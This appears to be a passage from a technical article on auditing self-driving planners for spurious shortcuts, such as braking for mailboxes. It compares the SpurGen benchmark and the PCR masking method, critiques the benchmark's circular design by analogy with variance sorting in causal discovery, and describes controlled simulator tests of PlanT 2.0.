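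A designer could also combine the two approaches by adding a mailbox rule to a scripted expert such as PDM-lite and training a planner on its drives. The expert would sometimes stop beside a mailbox on an empty road, and because only the mailbox would explain why the stop began, these drives would give the planner a strong training signal for the rule. The designer would have to re-run the original PDM-lite to get the labels, because removing a mailbox changes how the altered expert drives. The resulting shortcut may be easier to find than a natural one. In driving data from an ordinary town, mailboxes appear mostly beside crossings where drivers had a good reason to brake, and a planner may learn to use the mailbox only when the pedestrian is hard to see.

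## How well do audit methods find planted shortcuts?

To score an audit method on a planner with planted shortcuts, a researcher compares the method's flags with an answer key of the cases it should have flagged. Precision is the share of flags that match cases in the key, and recall is the share of the key's cases that the method flagged. If the key lists 10 mailboxes and a method flags 8 of them along with 12 cars, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53.

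F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, although their consequences differ. A missed shortcut stays in the planner, while a false alarm may lead a developer to weaken the planner's response to a car that it was right to brake for.

Guo and colleagues compared four methods on SpurGen, using the mock planner that brakes for mailboxes in every environment and for billboards only in sunny scenes. The scores are averages over five random versions of the benchmark, each with about 1,790 objects and 265 cases of spurious reliance. The last column is calculated from the precision.

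| Method | What it flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | Objects whose removal changes the plan a lot | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Physics only | Objects unlikely to get in the way | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 4.3 |
| Invariance only | Influential objects of a class whose influence differs between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 8.1 |
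| PCR | Influential objects unlikely to get in the way | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

Flagging every object would give a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. The physics method scored only slightly above this baseline, and the invariance method scored below it.

### Influence only

The influence method deletes each object from the planner's input and measures how far the plan moves. It then divides each shift by the largest shift in the scene:

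Ĩ_i = r_i / max_j r_j

Here r_i is the planner's reliance on object i, and Ĩ_i is the object's normalised influence, from 0 to 1. The method flags every object whose normalised influence is above 0.5. The idea comes from image classification, where *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks (2013)* covered one part of a picture after another with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output.

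This method works as an audit only if a strong influence indicates a shortcut, which it usually does not in a planner that drives sensibly. The mock planner reacts almost as strongly to vehicles and pedestrians as to mailboxes, and hardly at all to trees, so nearly all of the method's false alarms must have been vehicles and pedestrians. At 1.9 false alarms per correct flag, the method raised about 470 false alarms in a benchmark with about 555 real hazards. A developer who followed its list of flags would suppress most of the planner's proper responses.

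Dividing by the largest shift means that the most influential object in a scene always scores 1, so even a flawless planner gets at least one flag in every scene where any object affects its plan. If the planner reacts very strongly to a pedestrian, a mailbox that causes moderate braking can also score below 0.5 and go unflagged. Such mailboxes probably account for most of the 8% of cases that the method missed.

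### Physics only

The physics method flags every object whose geometric relevance score ρ, described earlier, is below 0.2. Guo and colleagues call this score the physics prior. It is the product of the detector's confidence, a class weight, and either the object's overlap with the ego vehicle's path or the urgency of a collision, whichever is larger.

The method found 91% of the planted cases because nearly all the mailboxes and billboards stand well away from the path. But it also flagged the trees, which make up almost half of all objects and which the planner ignores. The method never runs the planner, so it produces the same flags for every planner. It identifies objects that should not affect a planner, but an auditor wants to know which of them actually affect the one being audited.

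### Why does the invariance test miss a shortcut that works everywhere?

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find the causes of an outcome from data collected under several conditions, or environments. If a model includes all the direct causes, their relation to the outcome stays the same across environments, as long as the environment does not act on the outcome directly. The outcome's relation to a variable that is only correlated with it may change.

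*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this idea into a training method. Its example is a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference shows that pasture is not a stable sign of a cow.

They also give a small numerical example. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and let X₂ be an effect of Y, as a dashboard light is an effect of braking:

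Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ². The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has coefficient 1 for any σ². The best linear prediction from X₂ alone has coefficient σ² / (σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.976 where it is 20. With enough data from both environments, an analyst can see that the relation between X₂ and Y is not stable. But if σ² is 10 in both, the coefficient does not change, and X₂ looks as stable as the true cause, X₁.

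The mailbox shortcut in SpurGen is hidden in the same way. Guo and colleagues tested each class of object with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread inside each group. If a class had a significantly different influence in sunny, rainy and night scenes (p < 0.05), the method flagged the influential objects in that class. The invented averages below follow the mock planner's rules:

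| Class | Sunny | Rain | Night | Varies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | no | shortcut missed |
| Billboard | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | yes | shortcut found |
| Car cutting in | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | false alarm |
| Pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | yes | false alarm |

The published recall of 0.20 fits this pattern closely. Billboards in sunny scenes make up about a fifth of the answer key, so the method seems to have found nearly all of them and hardly any mailboxes. More scenes would not have helped it find the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in every environment, which leaves no difference between environments to detect.

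The false alarms occur because the planner is more cautious around cars that cut in during rain and around pedestrians at night. In both cases, the environment directly changes the planner's response, which violates the condition set by Peters and colleagues.

Their original procedure would also have treated the mailbox more cautiously. It identifies a variable as a cause only if that variable appears in every model that is stable across the environments. When the environments are too similar, many models pass, and if those models share no variable, the procedure identifies no causes. The version that Guo and colleagues tested has no such outcome. It leaves a class unflagged if the influence of that class does not vary detectably, and an auditor could easily take that as a sign that the planner's response is sound.

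A more basic problem is that invariance methods look for the causes of an outcome, and here the outcome is the planner's own braking. The mailbox does cause that braking, because a line of code links the two. A perfect search for the causes of the braking would therefore list both the mailbox and the pedestrian.

Invariance is more promising during training, when the outcome is what the human drivers did. If mailboxes stand beside crossings in one town and beside bus stops in another, their correlation with braking will differ between the towns, and a training method can use that difference. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this with text classifiers in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. In one set-up, they inserted a word that agreed with the correct label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, then reversed the relation in the test texts.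 They also produced shortcuts through a hidden common cause and through biased selection of texts. They tried all three kinds on three datasets.

Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training on the reversed texts in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On texts like those in training, where the shortcut still worked, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues stress that the method works only if the shortcut's strength varies between training environments. The F1 of 0.14 on SpurGen is therefore a poor guide to invariance methods in general, because it comes from one simple test on a planner whose main shortcut does not vary.

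### PCR: influence and physics combined

Guo and colleagues designed their own method, the Physics-grounded Causal Reliance score (PCR), to flag an object only if the planner relies on it and the physics prior is low. It is the audit part of their CADET framework. The score is

PCR_i = Ĩ_i · (1 − ρ_i) · (1 + λσ_i)

with a protective gate that sets it to zero if ρ_i is 0.6 or more. The method flags an object if its score is above 0.5. The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments: σ_i measures the variation and λ sets its weight. This factor has no effect on SpurGen, because each scene appears in only one environment and the variation for a single object is therefore unknown. The formula also has a lower limit of 0.2 for the prior, but as published the same expression applies on both sides of it.

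The following table applies the formula to an object with average values for its category. The influence of billboards in sunny scenes is an estimate that assumes the planner ignores all other billboards.

| Object | Influence Ĩ | Prior ρ | Ĩ · (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | flagged |
| Billboard, sunny | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | flagged |
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | protected, score set to 0 |
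| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 | protected, score set to 0 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not flagged |

Influence separates the mailbox from the tree, and the prior separates it from the vehicle. Neither can do both.

Individual objects differ from these averages, and PCR missed about 11% of the planted cases. Suppose a mailbox stands so close to the road that, given the uncertainty of its position, half of it seems to overlap the lane. With an overlap of 0.5, a detector confidence of 0.9 and a class weight of 1, its prior is 0.45. The planner brakes for it as hard as for any other mailbox, so its influence is still 0.84. But its score is only 0.84 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.46, so PCR doesn't flag it. At this influence, PCR misses any mailbox with a prior above about 0.40.

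PCR also misses mailboxes with little influence. If the planner's response to a mailbox is 0.4 of its strongest response in the scene, the score cannot exceed 0.4, however far the mailbox is from the road.

The few false alarms were mostly of another kind. Guo and colleagues report that PCR occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in. For example, an ego vehicle might be driving at 12 m/s, with a car 60 m ahead in the next lane driving at 10 m/s and drifting towards the ego lane at 0.3 m/s. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics (2025)* defines time to collision as the time left if both vehicles keep their present velocity, which here is 30 seconds along the road. If the urgency term counts only collisions within 5 seconds, it is zero. The car is 3.5 m from the centre of the ego lane and would need 5 seconds to reach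 the edge at 2 m, so a forecast over 2 or 3 seconds also shows no overlap. The prior is therefore zero, and if the planner is already slowing down for this car, PCR treats a sensible precaution as a shortcut. Because the prior extrapolates the car's present movement, it misses cues that a human driver might notice, such as the car's indicator.

### What the gate and the threshold do

Guo and colleagues present the gate as a guarantee that PCR never flags a physically plausible agent. On SpurGen, though, the gate is redundant. Influence is at most 1, so without the stability factor the score is at most 1 − ρ. An object with a prior ρ of 0.5 or more therefore cannot score above 0.5 and would go unflagged even without the gate. This probably explains why F1 hardly changed when they varied the gate threshold between 0.4 and 0.8. The gate matters only when the stability factor is active and can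 raise a plausible agent's score. It also cannot stop PCR from flagging a relevant agent with a low prior, such as the distant car.

The flagging threshold matters more. PCR's F1 was 0.94 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.92 at the default of 0.5, and 0.81 at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more of the weak and lane-edge mailboxes, and on SpurGen it adds few false alarms because vehicles and pedestrians usually score below 0.2.

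### Noise and weaker shortcuts

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with random errors in the objects' positions, velocities and confidence values. The columns give F1 for errors with increasing standard deviations:

| Method | No noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Physics only | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Invariance only | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
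| PCR | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

PCR loses very little, even though it depends on estimated positions. The influence method unexpectedly improves, probably because noise moves some real hazards out of the path, so the planner reacts to them less and the method flags fewer of them. The mailbox rule depends on the object's class, which the noise does not change. Real detectors also confuse classes and overlook objects, but this test includes neither error. If the detector mistakes a mailbox for part of a wall, the list has no separate entry for an auditor to delete.

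The strength of the shortcut made a bigger difference than noise. Guo and colleagues ran the methods on all four versions of their mock planner and added two simple controls. One control flags objects at random, and the other flags those with the lowest detector confidence. Both flagged the same share of objects as PCR. The table gives F1:

| Method | Weak reliance | Default | Strong reliance | Causal-heavy |
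|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Influence only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Physics only | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Invariance only | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| PCR | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

PCR came first on every planner, but its F1 was only 0.61 on the weak version, where it flagged 8% of objects, compared with 13% on the default planner. If the answer key has about the same number of cases for both planners, these figures imply that PCR missed roughly half of the cases on the weak version. Some of these misses may be harmless, since the key seems to include mailboxes that barely change the plan.

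The confidence control uses no information about the planner's behaviour or the road, yet it matched the influence method on the default planner and slightly beat it on two other planners. Detector confidence must therefore be a clue to which objects are shortcuts in SpurGen. A designer could remove the clue by drawing the confidence of mailboxes, trees and cars from the same distribution.

### Precision depends on how common shortcuts are

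About 15% of the objects in SpurGen are cases of spurious reliance. In a planner that has learned only a few shortcuts, the share would be much smaller, and the same method would then have a lower precision. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves (2020)* works out how precision changes with the ratio of positive to negative cases, while recall stays the same. With r for that ratio:

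precision = recall / (recall + false alarm rate / r)

The false alarm rate is the share of objects without spurious reliance that a method wrongly flags. On SpurGen, it is roughly 0.8% for PCR and 31% for the influence method. If only one object in 100 were a case of spurious reliance and the rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 95% to about 52% for PCR and from 34% to about 3% for the influence method. An auditor could still work with PCR's list, since about half the flags would be correct, but the influence method would produce too many false alarms for the auditor to pick out the real shortcuts.

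The rates would also change with the mix of objects. Trees make up more than half of the objects a method should not flag, and they are easy for PCR because the planner ignores them. A street with more distant cut-ins and fewer trees would produce more false alarms.

### What can an auditor learn without an answer key?

Most audits of real planners have no known shortcuts to check their results against. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested how much individual objects influence Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving model, in 210 street scenes from nuScenes. They used an image generator to paint out one object at a time and measured how far the model's average planned path moved. Removing a fire hydrant moved the path by 0.54 m on average, compared with 0.35 m for a car, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

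The model may be using hydrants as a shortcut, but there are other possible explanations. There were only 17 hydrants, and the average for the 1,566 cars presumably includes many that were parked or far away. Part of the measured influence may also be chance, because the model plans by drawing random samples. When Panda and colleagues ran it with three different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in a scene stayed in the top three. They also blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, which is not how it normally drives.

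Comparison with the recorded human path did not show which responses were wrong. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human's in 49.3% of cases, about what would be expected by chance. Among the most influential objects, an object's influence had almost no correlation with whether removing it helped.

SpurGen's key shows that about two thirds of the influence method's flags are wrong and that the invariance method misses the mailboxes. Without the key, an auditor could count each method's flags but not tell how many were correct. On real recordings, Guo and colleagues could report that PCR flagged fewer agents than the influence method and that suppressing those agents did less harm to the planner's open-loop scores, but they could not report the precision of either method. Recall is even harder to estimate than precision without a key, because an auditor can investigate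 each flag but has no list of the objects a method missed.

All four of SpurGen's mock planners have shortcuts, but it would also be useful to test audit methods on a planner without any. Adebayo and colleagues did this for explanation methods on image classifiers, including networks that did not rely on any of the planted cues to measure how often a method suggests a shortcut where there is none. A planner without shortcuts would be a hard case for PCR because PCR divides each object's shift by the largest shift in the scene. On a road lined only with trees, a trained planner's output might move by a centimetre when one tree disappears. If that is the largest shift in the scene, the tree's influence is 1 and its prior is close to zero, so PCR would flag it. A minimum shift in metres, below which no object counts as influential, would prevent this.

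The comparison also has a conflict of interest, since Guo and colleagues designed PCR, the scenes, the planted shortcuts and the answer key. They built the other three methods too, each of which uses only one kind of evidence, while PCR combines them. The scores show that influence and physics work better together than apart, but not how PCR would compare with a strong audit method from another group. A much simpler rule might do just as well on SpurGen by flagging every object with an influence above 0.5 unless it is a vehicle or a pedestrian. It would find the same 92% of cases as the influence method, with almost no false alarms, because an object's class reveals its role in SpurGen.

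## When does a synthetic benchmark favour the method it was built with?

A rule that flags every influential object except vehicles and pedestrians would do well on SpurGen only because of how Guo and colleagues wrote the scenes, and their own method may benefit in a similar way. If the designer of an audit method assumes that shortcuts attach to roadside objects, and also writes a generator that puts every shortcut object beside the road, a high score may reflect only that shared assumption. Guo and colleagues found a clear case of this circularity in one of their own tests and explained it in a revised version of *CADET*.

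### Masking the flagged objects

CADET contains a repair as well as an audit. Test-time causal masking deletes the objects that PCR flags from the planner's input and runs the planner again, without retraining it. With Q for all the objects in the scene, F for the flagged ones, e for the state of the ego vehicle and f for the planner, the repaired plan is

a† = f(Q \ F, e)

In one SpurGen scene, the mock planner brakes for three objects beside the road and plans to cover only 23.0 m. With those objects masked, it plans to cover 35.9 m. This is the largest change among the scenes that remained after Guo and colleagues excluded any in which the new plan would have reached an agent in the lane. In scenes like those excluded, needless braking for a mailbox can keep the vehicle away from a real hazard to which the planner responds too weakly.

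Guo and colleagues use three scores to judge a repair:

- Stability (the Causal Stability Index) is 1 minus the average change in the plan, on a normalised scale, when irrelevant objects change.
- Response (the Causal Response Index) is the share of correct responses to changed hazards, described earlier for the four mock planners.
- Consistency (the Causal Consistency Score) covers shifts in the distribution of the scenes. It stayed at 0.99 or above throughout the comparison, so it did not help to distinguish the methods.

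### Why a crude mask scores exactly 1.00

The first version of *CADET* measured stability by deleting the objects with a physics prior near zero and checking how far the plan moved. Masking raised the planner's stability from 0.46 to 0.95, but the mask and the test both chose objects by the physics prior.

The problem is easiest to see with a crude mask that deletes every object with a prior below 0.2, whether or not the planner responds to it. Let M be the objects that the mask deletes and P the objects that the test deletes. The test compares two plans:

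before the test deletion: f(Q \ M, e)

after the test deletion: f(Q \ (M ∪ P), e)

Every object in P has a prior near zero, so the mask has already deleted it, and M ∪ P equals M. The planner therefore receives identical input both times, its plan cannot change, and its stability is exactly 1. This holds for any planner, whether or not the deleted objects were really irrelevant. Guo and colleagues confirmed this on all four versions of their mock planner. The crude mask deleted 67% of all objects and scored 1.00 each time.

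PCR masks far fewer objects, so its score is not fixed at 1, but the test still favours it. Without the factor for variation between environments, PCR flags an object if Ĩ · (1 − ρ) is above 0.5. An object with a prior below 0.2 therefore stays unmasked only if its normalised influence is below 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The mask removes the low-prior objects that influence the plan most, and the test then measures the influence of the rest. A high score confirms that the masking works as programmed, but not that the planner was wrong to respond to the masked objects. Masking a stop sign with a prior of zero would also raise the score, even if the planner was right to stop for it.

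### Two replacement tests

In the revised version, Guo and colleagues added two tests that choose objects without calculating the prior. One uses the generator's parameters to delete only static objects that are well clear of the lane. The other inserts a new irrelevant object, which no mask could have deleted in advance, and measures how far the plan moves.

| Version and test | Stability without masking | Stability with PCR masking |
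|---|---|---|
| First version, deletion by prior | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Revised version, deletion by prior | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Revised version, insertion | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The gain from masking fell from 0.49 in the first version to 0.15 in the revised version. The new test explains little of this drop, because the old test gives a gain of only 0.18 in the revised version. Guo and colleagues must have changed something else between the versions, such as the planner, the scenes or the scaling of the plan changes. The similar results of the two tests in the revised version are some evidence that the flaw did not greatly exaggerate PCR's benefit on this planner.

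However, the replacement tests are still not independent of the prior. Both choose objects by their sideways distance from the lane, a main component of the prior, and the crude mask scores 0.99 on both. This is unsurprising for the deletion test, since a static object well clear of the lane has a prior near zero. Guo and colleagues describe insertion as a test that no masking rule can satisfy by deletion, but a mask that runs again on the changed scene can delete the new object before the planner responds to it, which is presumably how the crude mask reaches 0.99 on the insertion test.

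A harder test would insert irrelevant objects that a geometric mask keeps, such as a manhole cover in the lane. The mask would keep the cover because its overlap with the path gives it a high prior, and the score would fall if the planner braked for it.

Guo and colleagues still use the old deletion test for SparseDrive, a trained planner they audited on real recordings. SparseDrive's stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896 with PCR masking, even though the test favours the mask.

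### Reading stability together with response and the share masked

A planner that drove straight ahead whatever was in front of it would have perfect stability, so a stability score means little by itself. The table shows how the default mock planner performed when Guo and colleagues masked objects by different criteria, with stability measured by the old deletion test.

| Objects masked | Stability | Response | Share masked |
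|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Random choice | 0.87 | 0.63 | 13% |
| Lowest detector confidence | 0.90 | 0.69 | 13% |
| Flagged by the invariance test | 0.87 | 0.16 | 27% |
| High influence | 0.98 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Low prior (the crude mask) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Flagged by PCR | 0.98 | 0.69 | 13% |

Masking the most influential objects gives the same stability as PCR, but response falls from 0.69 to 0.17 because the mask also removes the cars and pedestrians that the planner should brake for. Random masking raises stability by 0.07, so part of the gain from any mask comes from leaving fewer objects in the scene. A fair comparison should therefore include a random mask of the same size.

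In Guo and colleagues' own results, masking the objects with the lowest detector confidence raised stability without lowering response on all four planners. The gains were smaller than PCR's with the same share of objects masked, but they contradict the paper's claim that PCR is the only method to improve stability while preserving response.

The crude mask also preserves response, so the only objection to it is the share of objects it masks. That objection is weak on SpurGen, where trees, mailboxes and billboards make up 69% of the objects and the crude mask deletes 67%. It removes nearly all the irrelevant objects and little else. A developer who cared only about these scores could skip the audit and delete everything beside the road. This is dangerous on streets where objects with a low prior matter, but SpurGen has few such streets.

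The response score cannot detect this danger, because Guo and colleagues choose its hazards by their high prior. PCR's gate keeps such objects from being masked and the crude mask leaves them in place, so neither mask can remove the hazards that the score tests. The unchanged response under both masks is largely a result of the design, as is the crude mask's perfect stability. Masking can still affect response indirectly. On the planner with strong shortcuts, PCR masking raised the response score from 0.66 to 0.69, perhaps because a planner that no longer brakes for a mailbox has more room to react to a car.

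### Does SpurGen ever set geometry against causal role?

Better stability tests would not remove a deeper objection, which concerns the scenes themselves:

1. In SpurGen, only mailboxes and billboards trigger shortcuts. They stand still, and nearly all of them are off the path.
2. The physics prior is close to zero for static objects off the path.
3. The hazards in SpurGen are in the path or moving into it, so most of them have a high prior.
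4. Geometry and causal role therefore agree about almost every object, and a test on these scenes cannot show which of them PCR follows when they disagree.

Guo and colleagues call the prior an external anchor because it does not depend on the planner's training data. But the benchmark's designers placed the objects with the same idea of relevance in mind, so the prior is not independent of the benchmark.

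The prior alone reaches an F1 of only 0.31 on SpurGen, compared with 0.92 for PCR. It should have scored much higher if the benchmark rewarded only geometry, so an audit method also has to measure what the planner responds to. But this result does little to answer the objection, because most of the prior's false alarms are trees, which test the influence half of PCR, and the objection concerns the other half.

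We can estimate from the published precision and recall how well geometry separates correct flags from false alarms. With about 265 planted cases, the influence method makes about 244 correct flags and 473 false alarms. PCR flags only objects that the influence method also flags, and makes about 236 correct flags and 12 false alarms. Adding the geometric prior removes about 97% of the false alarms and only 3% of the correct flags. On SpurGen, geometry therefore separates the two almost perfectly once the planner's influential objects are known.

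A benchmark that tested the prior would need all four combinations of geometry and role:

| | Geometry suggests it matters | Geometry suggests it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Slow car in the lane | Distant car drifting slowly towards the lane |
| Irrelevant | Oncoming car on a bend | Mailbox behind the kerb |

SpurGen consists almost entirely of slow cars in the lane, mailboxes behind the kerb, and similar objects. It also has a few distant cut-ins and some mailboxes at the lane edge, and PCR makes many of its mistakes on these. An oncoming car on a bend is a harder case. If the prior extends the car's current velocity in a straight line, it predicts that the car will enter the ego lane, although the car will follow the bend and stay in its own lane. A planner that brakes for every such car is using a shortcut, but the gate protects the car however strongly the planner responds to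 it.

If 30% of the planted cases were of this kind and PCR's performance on the rest stayed the same, its recall would fall from 89% to about 62%. Causal agents with a low prior would reduce precision instead. If 100 stop signs were added to the scenes and the planner correctly stopped for all of them, PCR would wrongly flag up to 100 more objects, and its precision could fall from 95% to about 68%.

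### An ablation with made-to-measure agents

PCR's factor for variation between environments has no effect on SpurGen, so Guo and colleagues tested it separately on 2,000 labelled agents. They built these populations to have the signals that the formula assumes. Local shortcuts, for example, look physically plausible but have an unstable influence. An ablation adds or removes one part of a method at a time to see what each contributes:

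| Signals used | Precision | Recall, global shortcuts | Recall, local shortcuts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Influence and prior | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Influence, prior and variation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Adding the prior improves precision but pushes most of the local shortcuts below the flagging threshold, so F1 falls. The variation factor recovers them. For example, an object with an influence of 0.84 and a prior of 0.5 scores 0.42, just below the threshold of 0.5. If its influence varies enough to add 30% to the score, the score rises to 0.55 and PCR flags the object.

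These results confirm that the formula works when shortcuts have the assumed signals, but they give no evidence that shortcuts in real planners have them. The assumed signals don't match SpurGen either, where the local shortcut is the billboard, the object with the lowest prior. The factor would also raise the scores of real hazards if the planner's response to them varies with the weather. For example, a cut-in car with an influence of 0.8 in rain and a prior of 0.45 scores 0.44 without the factor. The same 30% increase would raise the score to 0.57, turning a correct response into a false alarm.

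A more informative test would take a network that has learned a local shortcut, run it on the same scenes in sun, rain and darkness, and measure the variation instead of assuming it.

### When sorting by variance was enough

Researchers in causal discovery found a similar weakness in widely used benchmarks. They usually test an algorithm by drawing a random graph, making each variable a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, and checking whether the algorithm can recover the graph. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the variables' variances often reveal the graph.

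Take a chain in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, with weights of 1.5 and noise of variance 1. Each variable passes on its own variance, multiplied by the square of the weight, and the next one adds its noise:

Var(X₁) = 1

Var(X₂) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(X₃) = 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning. To measure this effect, Reisach and colleagues calculated the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. This share averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

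Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms of the time. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the naive algorithm lost its advantage and NOTEARS did far worse. In real measurements of proteins in cells, the agreement between variance and causal order was only 0.57. A variable's variance also depends on its units, so changing from metres to centimetres could change a scale-sensitive algorithm's result.

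The physics prior is a better guide than variance, because position and motion do affect which objects matter on a real road. But in both cases, a regular pattern in the generator can make one kind of method look stronger than it is. This can happen unintentionally, as NOTEARS benefited from the variance pattern even though its designers had not written the benchmark around it.

### Later attempts to fix the generators

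Rescaling the finished data only partly solves the problem. In the example, the correlation is 0.83 between X₁ and X₂ but 0.94 between X₂ and X₃. Rescaling doesn't change correlations, so this increase is still a clue to the direction of the chain. Reisach and colleagues had already noticed this, and *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) introduced a sorting algorithm based on a related pattern. The algorithm orders the variables by how much of each one's variance the others explain, and it works equally well on raw and rescaled data.

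Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, changed the generator to rescale each variable before it affects the next one. In the example, both correlations are then 0.83, and the sorting algorithms lose most of their advantage. Other algorithms could still recover parts of the graphs.

NOTEARS performed better on this data than on data rescaled at the end. Ormaniec and colleagues found that this is likely because, in large graphs, later variables accumulate so much variance that their own noise becomes tiny by comparison. Rescaling at the end then leaves relationships with almost no noise, which conflict with the algorithm's assumptions. The earlier fix of rescaling at the end therefore removed an unfair advantage for NOTEARS but also put it at a disadvantage.

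Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, report that in denser graphs from the new generator, the share of explained variance tends to fall along the causal order instead of rising. They argue that we should expect a mild tendency of this kind in real data, and propose another way to draw the weights and noise. They also cite two real datasets, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device, that show opposite extremes. No single pattern in a simulation could match both, so designers should test their algorithms with several generators.

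### Rules for a fairer benchmark

Separate groups should write the generator and the audit method. Someone who doesn't know how the method scores objects has no reason to place every shortcut beside the road. Once the scenes are public, others can tune their methods to them, so the benchmark's authors should also keep some private. Guo and colleagues say they are releasing SpurGen's code, which would let another group add new shortcuts and test PCR on them.

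The private scenes should contain types of shortcut that weren't used to develop the method. The five random versions of SpurGen vary the scenes but keep the same two shortcuts. A designer could develop a method with mailboxes and billboards, then test it on a planner that brakes for oncoming lorries in the far lane or fails to brake for pedestrians near a bus stop. The private set should also include causal agents that a geometric check would miss and irrelevant agents that it would flag, with a separate score for each group so that high scores on easy cases don't obscure failures.

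The objects used to test a repair should be chosen by their roles in the generator or by re-running the expert, never by a score that the repair also uses. This applies to tests of both stability and response. The hazards in response tests should cover the whole range of the prior, including distant cut-ins that a geometric mask might delete.

Every table of results should include simple rules for comparison. Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting how well variance predicts causal order and including their naive algorithm as a baseline. For driving, the equivalents are a rule based only on an object's class, the crude geometric mask and a random mask of the same size. A designer could also pair each causal object with each irrelevant one and report how often the causal object has the higher prior. A share of 0.5 would mean that the prior doesn't help identify which object is causal, while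 the average priors in SpurGen suggest a share close to 1. A target of 0.5 would be unrealistic because position and motion matter in real traffic, but the designer could score methods separately on the pairs in which the irrelevant object has the higher prior.

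## What have controlled simulator tests found in trained planners?

Unlike with SpurGen's mock planner, researchers don't have a list of a trained planner's shortcuts. They can still make one known change to a simulated scene, run the planner again and compare its driving, but they have to infer from its response what it has learned.

### Editing a planner's list of objects

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, ran controlled simulator tests on their own planner. PlanT 2.0 was trained on about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-lite, a rule-based expert. It receives a list of objects, with the class, position, size, orientation and speed of each, along with the route, the speed limit and a coarse map of the road. It outputs a path, which is used for steering, and a series of timed positions for the next two seconds, which are used to set the speed.

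A researcher can remove a traffic cone from this input by deleting one entry from the list. With a camera-based planner, the researcher would have to paint the cone out of the image, and the planner might respond to traces of the editing. PlanT 2.0 also receives the true position of everything on its list, so if it drives into a listed object, the cause is not a detection failure. It usually drives well, successfully completing 83.8% of the *Bench2Drive* routes, compared with 92.3% for the expert.

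A construction site in CARLA has a warning sign with cones behind it. When one blocks the ego vehicle's lane, the planner should steer around it. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited such a scene in three ways:

| Edit | Correct response | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Site moved to the opposite lane | Drive straight on | Swerves |
| Site moved to the right, beside the road | Drive straight on | Swerves |
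| Cones deleted, sign left in the lane | Steer around the sign | Drives straight at the sign |

The swerves are examples of spurious reliance, and the failure to avoid the sign is an example of a missed cause. A single learned rule, "change lane if there are cones", would explain all three results. Little in the training data would have corrected this rule. The object list included static objects only if they belonged to a construction site, because no others mattered in CARLA's standard scenarios. Cones therefore presumably appeared on the list only when the expert was about to change lane, so the planner could do well without checking which lane the cones were in.

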